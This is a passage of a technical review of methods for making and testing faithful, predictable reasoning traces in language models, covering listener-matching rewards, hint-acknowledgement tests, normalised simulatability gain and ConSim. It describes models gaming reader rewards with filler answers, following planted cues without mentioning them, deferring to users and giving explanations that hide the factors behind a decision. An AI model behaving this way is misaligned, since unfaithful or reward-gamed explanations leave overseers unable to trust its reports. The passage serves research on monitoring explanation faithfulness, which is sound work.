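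where $L(x, z^{(p)})$ is listener $L$'s answer from the question and the first fraction $p$ of the trace. The speaker earns as much for a wrong answer that the listeners share as for a right one.

BOW's theorem doesn't apply directly here, because the first step of its proof fails. The next word of a passage is fixed before the model writes anything, but the speaker's answer comes after its trace and may depend on the trace. If the speaker writes "48, and 9 more" and answers 57, even an ideal listener needs the trace to predict 57.

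There is a different way around the trace, though. The speaker can change its answer to one that listeners would give anyway. Suppose the right answer to a hard puzzle is C, but listeners who see only the question usually say B. The speaker tries two responses:

| Response | Matches with the trace | Matches from the question alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning towards C | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 |
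| Filler, then B | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 0 |

REMUL's reward favours the filler, and subtracting the input-only baseline would make it favour the sound reasoning instead. The 2020 game prevented this by letting the reader influence only the explanations, whereas REMUL's reward applies to the whole response. The paper doesn't report how often listeners match the speaker without a trace, so we can't tell how much of the reward could come from the question alone.

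Two ablations, in which the researchers changed the listeners and trained again, bear on this. The speaker was Qwen3-14B, and the usual listeners were Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Ministral-3-14B. "Hint use" is a test of the trained speaker. The researchers suggest an answer in the prompt and, where the speaker changes its answer, check whether the trace acknowledges the suggestion. These are the results on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a mixed set of reasoning problems, and ZebraLogicBench, a set of logic puzzles:

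| Listeners | BBEH accuracy | BBEH hint use | Zebra accuracy | Zebra hint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% | 56.7% | 32.6% | 67.3% |
| Three different models | 33.3% | 59.3% | 35.7% | 70.1% |
| Three copies of the speaker | 33.6% | 57.3% | 35.4% | 68.0% |
| One model, chosen at random | 29.2% | 56.1% | 32.0% | 68.5% |

Most of the gain in hint use disappears when the listeners are copies of the speaker. This may be because copies often reach the speaker's answer from the question alone, so the trace adds little, or because they share the speaker's habits, so the speaker has less need to write clearly. The ablations can't distinguish these explanations, and they rest on small numbers. On BBEH, there were 34 acknowledgements out of 60 with no training and 35 out of 59 with three different listeners.

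### Matching and correctness pull in different directions

The researchers tried the matching reward alone, a correctness reward alone, the two added together, and REMUL's final recipe. These are the average changes from the original models over four sets of reasoning problems, in percentage points:

| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 hint use | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
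| Matching only | −3.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
| Correctness only | +2.8 | −2.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Both rewards added | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| REMUL | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

Accuracy may have fallen under the matching reward because the speaker sometimes moved towards popular wrong answers, though the paper doesn't test this. The model trained on the sum of the two rewards did worse than the original model on every average. During that training, the matching part of the reward rose slowly and the correctness part hardly moved.

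REMUL therefore trains in two stages, first with the matching reward and then with ordinary supervised training on the correct answers, which applies no loss to the words of the trace. The second stage recovers accuracy, but if a trace leads to 57 and the correct answer is 39, the model learns to write 39 after that trace. This could weaken the link between trace and answer that the first stage was meant to strengthen, and may be one reason REMUL's gains in hint use are smaller than those of matching alone.

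The size of the gains in hint use is uncertain. For Qwen3, the average gain of 4.1 points has a sampling error of about 3 points, because three of the four datasets had 151 or fewer changed answers. The evidence that hint use rose is more convincing, because matching alone raised it for both models on all four datasets. The researchers detect acknowledgement by searching for phrases such as "You said" and "I agree", so a model that became more deferential might also score higher. REMUL did make Qwen3 slightly more likely to change its answer to match a suggestion (41.8% compared with 38.6%).

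The evidence suggests that the listener reward does not encourage a speaker to name its answer in the first quarter of the trace, where every listener would see it. When the researchers cut traces short and made the speaker answer immediately, the speaker trained on matching alone needed more of its trace than the original model did. Their score for this, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.054 on average. A less accurate model may score higher for that reason alone, because the score is based on accuracy at each cut. However, REMUL's score also rose, by 0.033, while its accuracy improved.

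REMUL's traces also contained fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on". Traces with fewer reversals are easier to continue, but they are less complete records if the model still internally considers and rejects ideas that it leaves out of the trace.

Kim and Lee avoid the trade-off by using two texts. They train one model, the solver, only for correctness. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution for a verifier and must keep the solver's answer. On grade-school maths, the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate and the solver's own were 57.0%, while an ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people. Even if the translations are very clear, they explain why an answer might be right, and the solver's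 own trace can keep drifting.

### Readers that took no part in training

A reader's score depends partly on how well a trace explains the answer and partly on the reader's quirks, such as a tendency to trust a certain phrase. Suppose a model writes five traces that explain its answer equally well, and a reader happens to predict correctly from them 3, 4, 4, 5 and 7 times out of 9. Training makes the model more likely to write the trace that scored 7. The reader's average rises although the explanations are no better, and a reader with different quirks would show no improvement.

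In one experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score and let each round run until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Training new verifiers on the resulting answers generally made them harder to fool, but human judges did no better from one round to the next. The researchers warn that this human test was a pilot with design flaws. The human results for their main method are better evidence because the contractors who served as judges played no part in the reward.

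BOW lacks a comparable check for prediction. To show that the traces remained informative after the breadth penalty, Shen and colleagues turned five benchmarks into next-word problems, and BOW did best among the trained methods in 7 of 10 comparisons. But the reader was the same frozen scorer, with the same prompt, that had supplied the reward. When they trained with other scorers, average benchmark scores rose slightly. This shows that the method doesn't depend on one scorer, but not that a new scorer could predict the next word from traces written for the old one.

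Markovian training has the best evidence from new readers, since its traces were useful to three outside models. But testing a trace on a new reader only reveals quirks that the reader doesn't share. Nearly every language model can copy a stated answer, continue a quoted passage or guess a popular option, so a trace that relies on any of these will still be useful to a new reader.

Other tests can catch what a new reader misses. REMUL inserted mistakes into traces to see whether the speaker's answer changed, and had GPT-OSS-20B, which had not been a listener, rate the traces for legibility. The model trained only on matching improved on both. Training a version of Qwen3 directly on hint use, one sign of faithfulness, raised hint use by 12.6 points on average but improved nothing else that was measured. On all four datasets, that model became less sensitive to inserted mistakes and needed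 less of its trace to answer.

Jia and colleagues keep readers out of the reward. In one of their methods, the reward depends only on the answer, but the model learns only from what the network computes at the trace's tokens, not at those of the question or answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on maths problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training. When it followed one, its trace mentioned the hint about 90% of the time, while the ordinary model's mentions became rarer as training went on. An outside reader was also less uncertain about the answer after reading the trace. Since no reader was part of the reward, the model can't have learned that reader's quirks, but it could still have helped the reader by stating its answer more plainly. That would help much less with predicting what the model would say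 if the question changed.

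## Predicting the model's answers to changed questions

A reader given the explanation "It is 39" knows how the model answered the pen question, but not how it would answer if Mia gave away 15 pens. Asking the reader about a changed question therefore removes most of the advantage an explanation gets from restating the answer. The changed question is a counterfactual input, and an explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps a reader predict the model's answers to such inputs.

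Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications. Ana has three years' experience and a bachelor's degree, and the model rejects her. It might explain this in either of two ways:

- Restatement: "Ana is not a good fit for this role, so I would reject her application."
- Criterion: "The role calls for at least five years' experience, and Ana has three."

A researcher then submits two altered versions of Ana's application:

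| Change | Model's answer | Reader with the restatement | Reader with the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years' experience instead of three | Interview | Reject | Interview |
| A master's degree instead of a bachelor's | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The reader with the restatement gets the second case right only by repeating the original answer. Someone who knew that the model had rejected Ana but had seen no explanation could do the same. Tests of this kind therefore usually give readers the original answer in both conditions, so that an explanation that only restates it doesn't improve their predictions.

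A trace in odd notation can still help a reader predict the model's answers. From "48 over 9 leaves 39", a careful reader can infer that "over" means subtraction and predict that the model will answer 33 if Mia gives away 15 pens. A reader who took "over" to mean division would predict the wrong answer.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) requires an explanation to generalise, by showing how the model reasons about other inputs, and to be precise, by creating expectations that match what the model does. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example of imprecision. A model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim, so the reader expects the same answer about starfish. If the model then answers that starfish don't swim, its explanation was misleading, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

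### Hints that newer models ignore

Hint-based tests, including the one behind REMUL's hint-use scores, change the question by adding a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". An explanation fails if the model follows the cue without mentioning it.

Such a test can reveal an unfaithful explanation only when the model follows the hint. A model that follows hints on 300 of 1,000 questions provides 300 explanations to examine, while one that follows them on 5 provides only 5. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. They report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's system card states that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Resisting hints is desirable, but it is little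 evidence of how well a model explains its other decisions.

Cues still change some models' answers. Hase and Potts used six kinds of cue, which changed GPT-OSS-120B's answers to exam questions 35% of the time on average. Without a cue, its answers differed between two random samples only 4% of the time.

### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues wanted a measure that would stay informative as models improved. A reader sees a question, the target model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the answer to the changed question with and without the model's explanation. Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

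$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG divides how much explanations improve readers' accuracy over having no explanation by the largest improvement possible. For the target model Qwen3-32B, explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This removed about 10.3 of the 28.8 points of error, which gives an NSG of 35.6%. A negative NSG means the explanations misled readers on balance.

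The changed questions came from seven existing datasets. Six are tables of records about patients, employees, bank customers and similar groups, and the seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers turned each record into a short description and paired it with another that differed in at most two features. For example, two patients might differ only in age and cholesterol. Every question had two possible answers, and each dataset had 1,000 pairs.

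Using existing records avoids some impossible cases. An earlier method, which edits one feature at a time, changed a breast cancer patient's age from her sixties to her thirties but still listed her as having reached menopause after 40. Keeping the records similar also helps because a reader may otherwise need to know the model's beliefs as well as its reasoning. For example, if a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, the reader still can't predict whether it will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill without knowing its estimate of the bill's weight.

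The 18 target models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models served as readers: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. These are the results for six of the target models, with accuracy averaged over the readers:

| Target model | Without explanation | With explanation | NSG | All five readers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
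| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The smallest models did worst, but above a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. Gemma 3 4B scored highest.

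The last column shows what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading explanations, meaning that all five readers predict wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures, without mentioning gender. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

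The column probably overstates how often explanations mislead, because it can include cases that every reader would also have gotten wrong without the explanation. Some target models also answer inconsistently, so no explanation could let a reader predict every answer. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, still far above the 35.6% reached with its explanations.

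Even after normalising, NSG also depends on which model reads the explanations. On average across target models, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a reader from 65.0% to 76.9%, removing 34% of its errors, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, removing 23%.

Much of the benefit of explanations came from correcting a bias toward predicting that the answer would change. When the target model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 17.2% to 11.8%. The explanations might correct this bias by identifying what matters to the answer, or merely by making the original answer sound firm. Adding a comparison group that receives emphatic restatements of the answer would help separate these possibilities. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the further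 problem that model readers can bypass explanations.

Mayne and colleagues measured NSG at successive stages of training for the open Olmo 3 models. NSG rose during post-training, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reached its highest score, 34.3%, after its final round of RLVR. This suggests that rewarding correct answers need not make a model's explanations less predictive, at least in this family.

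### Training traces to predict other answers

Hase and Potts made this kind of prediction the goal of training. In counterfactual simulation training, the target model answers an original question $x$ with a trace $z$ and an answer $\hat{y}$, and also answers a changed question $x'$ with $\hat{y}'$. The reader $g$ predicts the second answer, and the trace scores

$$F = \mathbb{1}\big[g(x, z, \hat{y}, x') = \hat{y}'\big]$$

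The reader also makes a prediction without the trace. Traces that change a wrong prediction to a right one, or the reverse, get a weight of 5 in training so that they have more influence.

If a trace fails, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to find a version from which the reader predicts correctly. Training then makes successful traces more likely and failed ones less likely. With $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the two traces and $R$ for the weight, the loss is

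$$-R\log p(z^+, \hat{y}^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\big(1 - p(z^-, \hat{y}^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

where $\hat{y}^+$ and $\hat{y}^-$ are the answers that follow each trace, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents the logarithm from becoming infinite. The method also trains on some of the model's existing answers to changed questions, to keep those answers stable.

Hase and Potts used two kinds of changed question, in separate training runs:

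- For planted cues, the original question contains a cue and the changed question omits it. There are only two options, so if the cue changed the model's answer, the model would choose the other option without it.
- For general changes, a language model writes a related question, perhaps by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different object. The researchers looked for questions on which the target model and the reader disagreed about the right answer, so that the reader couldn't succeed just by answering for itself.

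The reader in the main experiments was Qwen3-235B, which made its predictions without writing out any reasoning. The first version of the paper gives these accuracies for GPT-OSS-120B on SNLI:

| Changed question | Reader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue removed | With trace | 58.4% | 93.4% |
| Cue removed | Without trace | 57.9% | 63.1% |
| General change | With trace | 67.5% | 69.4% |
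| General change | Without trace | 66.3% | 66.3% |

After training, the trace raised the reader's accuracy by 30.3 points in the cue test and 3.1 points in the general test. Without the trace, the reader made nearly as many errors in the general test as in the cue test. NSG, the share of those errors that the trace removed, was about 82% in the cue test and 9% in the general test.

Accuracy is an awkward measure for cues, because it depends on how often they work. If cues changed 40% of a model's answers, a reader who always predicted no influence would be right 60% of the time. A later version of the paper therefore uses G-mean:

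$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

G-mean is the geometric mean of recall and specificity. Recall is the share of influenced answers that the reader detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A reader that never reported influence would therefore have a G-mean of zero. Training raised G-mean by 31 to 48 points across four datasets, while G-mean without the trace stayed roughly flat.

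The later version also averages over five training runs, which makes the general gains look smaller. The trace's contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on SNLI, and from 1.5 to 3.0 on questions about whether an excuse or claim was justified. On two other datasets, the reader improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, with or without the trace. There was no improvement on exam questions.

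### Mentioning a cue and explaining a decision

On SNLI, the reader detected 87% of influenced answers after the model was trained, up from 12% before, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. The trained model's traces must therefore have contained information about whether the cue had mattered, rather than just mentioning every cue the model saw.

But a trace can convey that information just by stating the answer. In one question, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. The trained model argues that the answer is yes, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers no. To predict the answer to the changed question, the reader only has to copy the "yes" from the trace.

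Leakage therefore still occurs, but in a different form. Restating the original answer doesn't help, but a model that knows which part of the question will change can also state its answer to the changed question. That statement is accurate and would be useful to anyone monitoring for undue deference. However, the model can make it without explaining the rest of its decision or knowing how it would respond to any other change.

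Hase and Potts tested how much it matters whether the model knows what will change. They moved the cue into the changed question, so the model had to say in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It could only guess which of the six cues would appear, and a trace about the wrong one didn't help the reader. Hase and Potts suggest that this may partly explain the small gains on general changes, which are also hard to anticipate.

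The skill carried over to new cues and datasets, but Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the cue setting and the general one. Training also helped little with cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an option, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that opposed one.

The training may also have changed how the model reaches its answers. In the printed examples, the model first works out the answer it would give without the cue, then defers to the cue. If it previously went straight to the suggested answer, the new traces may accurately describe a new procedure. A developer might be happy with that result, but it would not mean that the model had learned to describe the old procedure.

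When a reader correctly predicts the model's answers after general changes, the trace can look more like an explanation. One SNLI question asks whether a man with a backpack who looks at white objects on the ground must be hiking. Before training, the trace said that he might be on a street, so the reader expected the answer to change when a new version put him on a mountain trail, but it didn't. After training, the trace said that he could just be standing there, and the reader correctly predicted that the answer would stay the same. This reason still applies on the trail, and the model could have given it without anticipating that change.

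### Traces compared with other explanations

Explanations other than the trace may also help predict a model's answers. The model can justify its answer afterwards, or researchers can run a separate attribution method, which alters parts of the input to see which of them affect the output. Verbalising an attribution means putting its result into words, as in "The model mainly relies on the following sentence".

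In their study of questions about Wikipedia passages, Hong and Roth compared all three. The changed question was a different question about the same passage, and GPT-5-mini had to predict the target model's answer. These are its gains in exact-match accuracy, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Attribution, most influential sentence quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
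| After-the-fact explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Attribution, most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Traces did much better than the other explanations, but GPT-5-mini couldn't see the passage, and this favours any explanation that quotes it. For Llama, even a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by about 4.5 points, more than the reworded version of the most influential evidence did. Llama's traces also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when the reader had to predict the other two models' answers, so roughly three-quarters of their value came from information that wasn't specific to Llama.

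The advantage of traces disappears in two other comparisons. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which don't rely on a hidden passage. Traces raised a weaker reader's accuracy by an average of 30.2 points, and after-the-fact explanations raised it by 31.5. For a stronger reader, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Some of these gains may reflect a greater willingness to guess. Without explanations, the weaker reader answered only 40.5% of one set of questions correctly, which suggests that it often declined to choose between yes and no.

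Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models gave to users had a higher NSG than their reasoning traces. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the important factors may have been harder to find in the traces. The models also received explicit instructions to explain their decisions in the answer, whereas a trace has to help the model reach a decision.

### Which inputs, and whose reasons

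The choice of changed questions can determine whether explanations seem to help. In Mayne and colleagues' study, NSG averaged 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. NSG also fell as the researchers allowed more features to change. In the StrategyQA study, the largest gains came from different kinds of change for weak and strong readers.

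*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results from transcripts of model behaviour outside standard test questions. Five readers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the models' behaviour no better with the original models' explanations than with the transcript alone. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker readers but hurt the stronger ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that different tasks may explain why their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' findings.

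Even on well-chosen inputs, a general description of a model can predict its answers without giving the reason for a particular answer. *Self-CTRL* (2026) explicitly aims for descriptions that predict behaviour on related inputs. In its example, a model's description of itself might be that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If accurate, this description would be very useful to an auditor, even though the policy is poor.

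Such a description may not explain an individual case. Suppose the screening model rejects Ben, who has eight years' experience, because of a two-year gap in his career. Its explanation is that it generally interviews people with at least five years' experience and rejects people with less. Ten changed versions of Ben's application remove the gap, and five of them also cut his experience to three years. The model rejects those five and interviews the other five. A reader who predicts rejection every time gets five right, while a reader who applies the stated rule gets all ten. The explanation therefore earns an NSG of 1, even though it omits the career gap that led the model to reject Ben.

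Much of the measured gain may come from general knowledge of the subject. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The other model had no access to the target model's reasoning, but its explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the original NSG, depending on the model family. It could describe what usually matters, such as age in heart disease, and the target model probably relied on many of the same factors.

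A model's own explanations were still consistently better than another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short service, while Sonnet cited several factors, including low pay and a junior position. When her record instead showed longer service and more education, the two models disagreed. All five readers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

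## Model readers that answer without using the explanation

A reader can sometimes predict a model's answer without any explanation, by answering the question itself. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to keep people from succeeding this way. Undergraduates studied examples of a classifier's predictions, first without explanations and then with them. After each round, they predicted its output on new inputs shown without explanations. The researchers balanced these inputs between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, so a student who always gave the correct label would score about 50%.

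Few explanations helped. The best result came from LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the prediction. It raised accuracy by 11 points on records of people's incomes, but none of the five methods clearly helped with film reviews.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as readers instead, and ran more than 24,000 experimental settings for about $7.

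### How ConSim works

ConSim tests explanations of text classifiers in three phases:

1. The reader gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a general explanation of the classifier.
2. It sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, and in some versions an explanation of each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts. These come without explanations, which would give away the output.

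The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts. The explanations are concepts, which are patterns in the network's activations labelled with the words that trigger them most strongly. For example, if the classifier infers people's occupations from their biographies, a concept labelled "Dentistry, teeth" might count in favour of "dentist".

With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt used the real class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that the reader was taking a shortcut instead of using the concepts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which Poché also led, followed up with new classifiers, six datasets and four readers of up to 15 billion parameters. It broadly reproduced ConSim's ranking of concept methods, and also tested attributions, such as LIME's, and written rationales.

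### Solving the task instead of simulating the classifier

In the version of the test with the least information, the reader saw only the task description and the class names. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports scores above 0.7 on several datasets, even though the reader had no information about the classifier.

Let $a$ be the share of the classifier's correct predictions that the reader matches, and $b$ the share of its errors that the reader matches. Because half the predictions are errors, the score is

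$$\frac{a + b}{2}$$

A score of 0.7 means that $a + b = 1.4$. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, $b$ must be at least 0.4, so the reader matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its predictions. A reader that solved the task perfectly would match none of the errors and score 0.5.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

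Some of the classifier's errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous texts. If a biography describes a psychologist who teaches at a university, both the classifier and the reader might choose "professor" even though the dataset's label is "psychologist".

On IMDB film reviews, by contrast, every reader matched the correct labels more than 90% of the time with the barest prompt. But whatever the prompt, the readers matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. They were again solving the task themselves, and they made so few mistakes that they could match few of the classifier's. The same reader behaviour can therefore produce a score of 0.7 on one dataset and 0.5 on another, and neither score necessarily depends on the explanations.

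### Small gains, and what they leave open

For three of the four readers, average scores across the prompts were mostly between 0.64 and 0.68. Concepts generally improved scores by one to three points. Attributions clearly helped only one reader, Qwen-3.5-9B, and rationales didn't reliably help any. The fourth reader, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with every kind of explanation, though one of the five drops could easily have been due to chance.

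The result for rationales is weak evidence about reasoning traces. The classifiers can't generate text, so small language models wrote their rationales. A model's account of its own answer might contain information that these rationales lacked.

Very different concepts could lead to the same score. In a test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method's main concept for dentists was "Dentistry, teeth", which counted in favour of the class, while another's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against it. Both methods averaged 0.712, although the first concept looks much more suitable.

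The researchers hypothesize that readers rely mainly on their prior knowledge of the task. In support of this, explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where that knowledge was less useful. Instructing readers to reproduce the classifier's output, even where their own answers differed, generally lowered scores. Claude Opus 4.6 similarly corrected students' flawed working despite instructions to follow it.

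However, the researchers caution that small effects don't prove the readers ignored the explanations. Between 10% and 23% of predictions differed between prompts, far more than the net gain. Some of these changes must come from chance or from the examples, but the explanations may also have corrected some predictions and made others wrong.

This happened in *Would this change your answer?*, where Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It could consult three tools that describe a model's activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions overall, but their output made some predictions better and others worse. A more direct test of whether readers use explanations would be to give them the wrong ones, such as the dentist concepts for surgeons, and count how many predictions change.

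### When hiding the class names rewards revealing them

To prevent the shortcut, ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 0". A reader who recognises a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label means surgeon. With these labels, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's scores.

But an explanation can produce this improvement just by revealing what the labels mean. To demonstrate this, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* introduces a baseline whose only concepts are the class names, so its explanation of Class 0 is "surgeon". Like a vacuous rationale, this explanation gives no information about why the classifier chose that class.

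With the real names visible, this baseline's score differed by only 0.002 from the score with no explanation. With the names hidden, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best concept method tested, a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's advantage over no explanation was therefore about 0.12 with the names hidden, compared with at most 0.02 with them visible. Most of that increase probably came from words like "teeth", which reveal that a label means dentist. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't prevent this, because related words would still reveal them.

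The way ConSim selects its examples makes such clues especially valuable. If the classifier is wrong on half of the examples in a two-class task, positive reviews will have the label Class 0 about as often as Class 1. The reader can then learn little from the examples about what the labels mean, so an explanation that includes their meanings helps a lot.

The researchers recommend including a baseline of this kind whenever a test hides the class names. They also advise using:

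- more of the classifier's errors, to bring out behaviour specific to it;
- several readers, with separate results for each and a preference for more capable ones;
- enough repetitions for stable estimates, with the size of each effect reported as well as its statistical significance;
- new or difficult tasks that readers can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

Adding errors helps only up to a point in two-class tasks. If the classifier were wrong on every text, a reader could learn from the examples to always choose the incorrect label, and would score perfectly without understanding anything else about the classifier.

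### Which lessons apply to reasoning traces

ConSim's readers have to learn something general from explained examples and apply it to new texts. A reader of a reasoning trace usually sees the trace for the question whose answer it must predict, so it can finish the calculation from "48 less 9", or copy the answer if the trace states it. The gains of one to three points are therefore a poor guide to how much traces help. They are more relevant to tests like Pruthi and colleagues' student test, which also withholds explanations when it measures success.

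The problem of shared knowledge does apply to traces, and it affects even the target model's mistakes. Suppose the pen question says that Mia gives away all but 9 of her 48 pens. The correct answer is 9, but a model that misreads the question may subtract and answer 39. A reader prone to the same misreading will also answer 39, with or without the trace. Testing only on mistakes therefore doesn't remove the need for an input-only baseline. A better measure is the gain on those mistakes:

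$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x, z,\ \hat{y} \neq y) - \mathrm{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x,\ \hat{y} \neq y)$$

Here both accuracies cover only the questions that the target model got wrong.

Some trace tests hide the question from the reader, much as other tests hide class names. Hiding information makes the reader depend more on the text, but it also means that a text can help just by restating what was hidden. In both BOW and Hong and Roth's Wikipedia experiment, quoting the hidden passage could have this effect. A fair baseline would give the reader the missing information without any reasoning, for example by only quoting the passage.

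### Higher scores from stronger readers

A stronger reader usually predicts more answers correctly, but this can make the score less informative about the traces. Suppose two readers see 100 questions under three conditions:

| Reader | No trace | Filler as the trace | Good trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50 right | 50 right | 75 right |
| Stronger | 90 right | 90 right | 93 right |

The stronger reader scores higher with filler than the weaker one does with good traces. The stronger reader makes only three more correct predictions with good traces than with filler, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The weaker reader makes 25 more with good traces than with filler.

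Mayne and colleagues' five readers followed this pattern. The three weakest gained 11 to 12 points, and the two strongest gained about 5. Even a normalised gain can't recover the information lost when a reader would have been right without the explanation. The readers still agreed fairly well on which models explained themselves best, scoring 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement about the ranking) to 1 (complete agreement).

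Making the reader stronger can also lower the score, as the film reviews show. A reader matches a target model's mistake only if it chooses the same wrong answer. Suppose a weaker reader is wrong on 80% of the questions the target gets wrong and chooses the target's answer in 40% of those cases, so it matches 32% of the target's mistakes. A stronger reader that is wrong on 50% of the same questions and chooses the target's answer in 60% of those cases matches only 30%. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, but this alone doesn't imply that a stronger reader matches more mistakes overall.

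Using a very weak reader doesn't solve this either, because it may not be able to use a good explanation. *Would this change your answer?* raises this possibility for long transcripts, where even a largely correct explanation may not directly address the change the reader is asked about.

People may differ from both kinds of model reader. In Hong and Roth's StrategyQA study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A model reader agreed with the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so how much explanations help it is a poor estimate of how much they help people.

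A strong reader can still be useful if it is scored only on cases where it is unsure without help. *Would this change your answer?* did this for a reasoning model by keeping the claims to which the unaided reader gave a probability between 25% and 75%. About 65% of the claims remained, and the tools still didn't help. Selecting by uncertainty is safer than keeping only the cases the reader got wrong, because changing a wrong prediction can only raise the score, so even a useless explanation could seem to help.

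## Readable traces the model did not use, and useful traces people cannot read

A target model can produce an answer without using its trace, even when the trace is readable, just as a reader can predict an answer without using the explanation. A model can also depend on a trace that people can't follow. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the text, such as the model's activations or an experiment that changes the trace.

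### Answers that activations give away early

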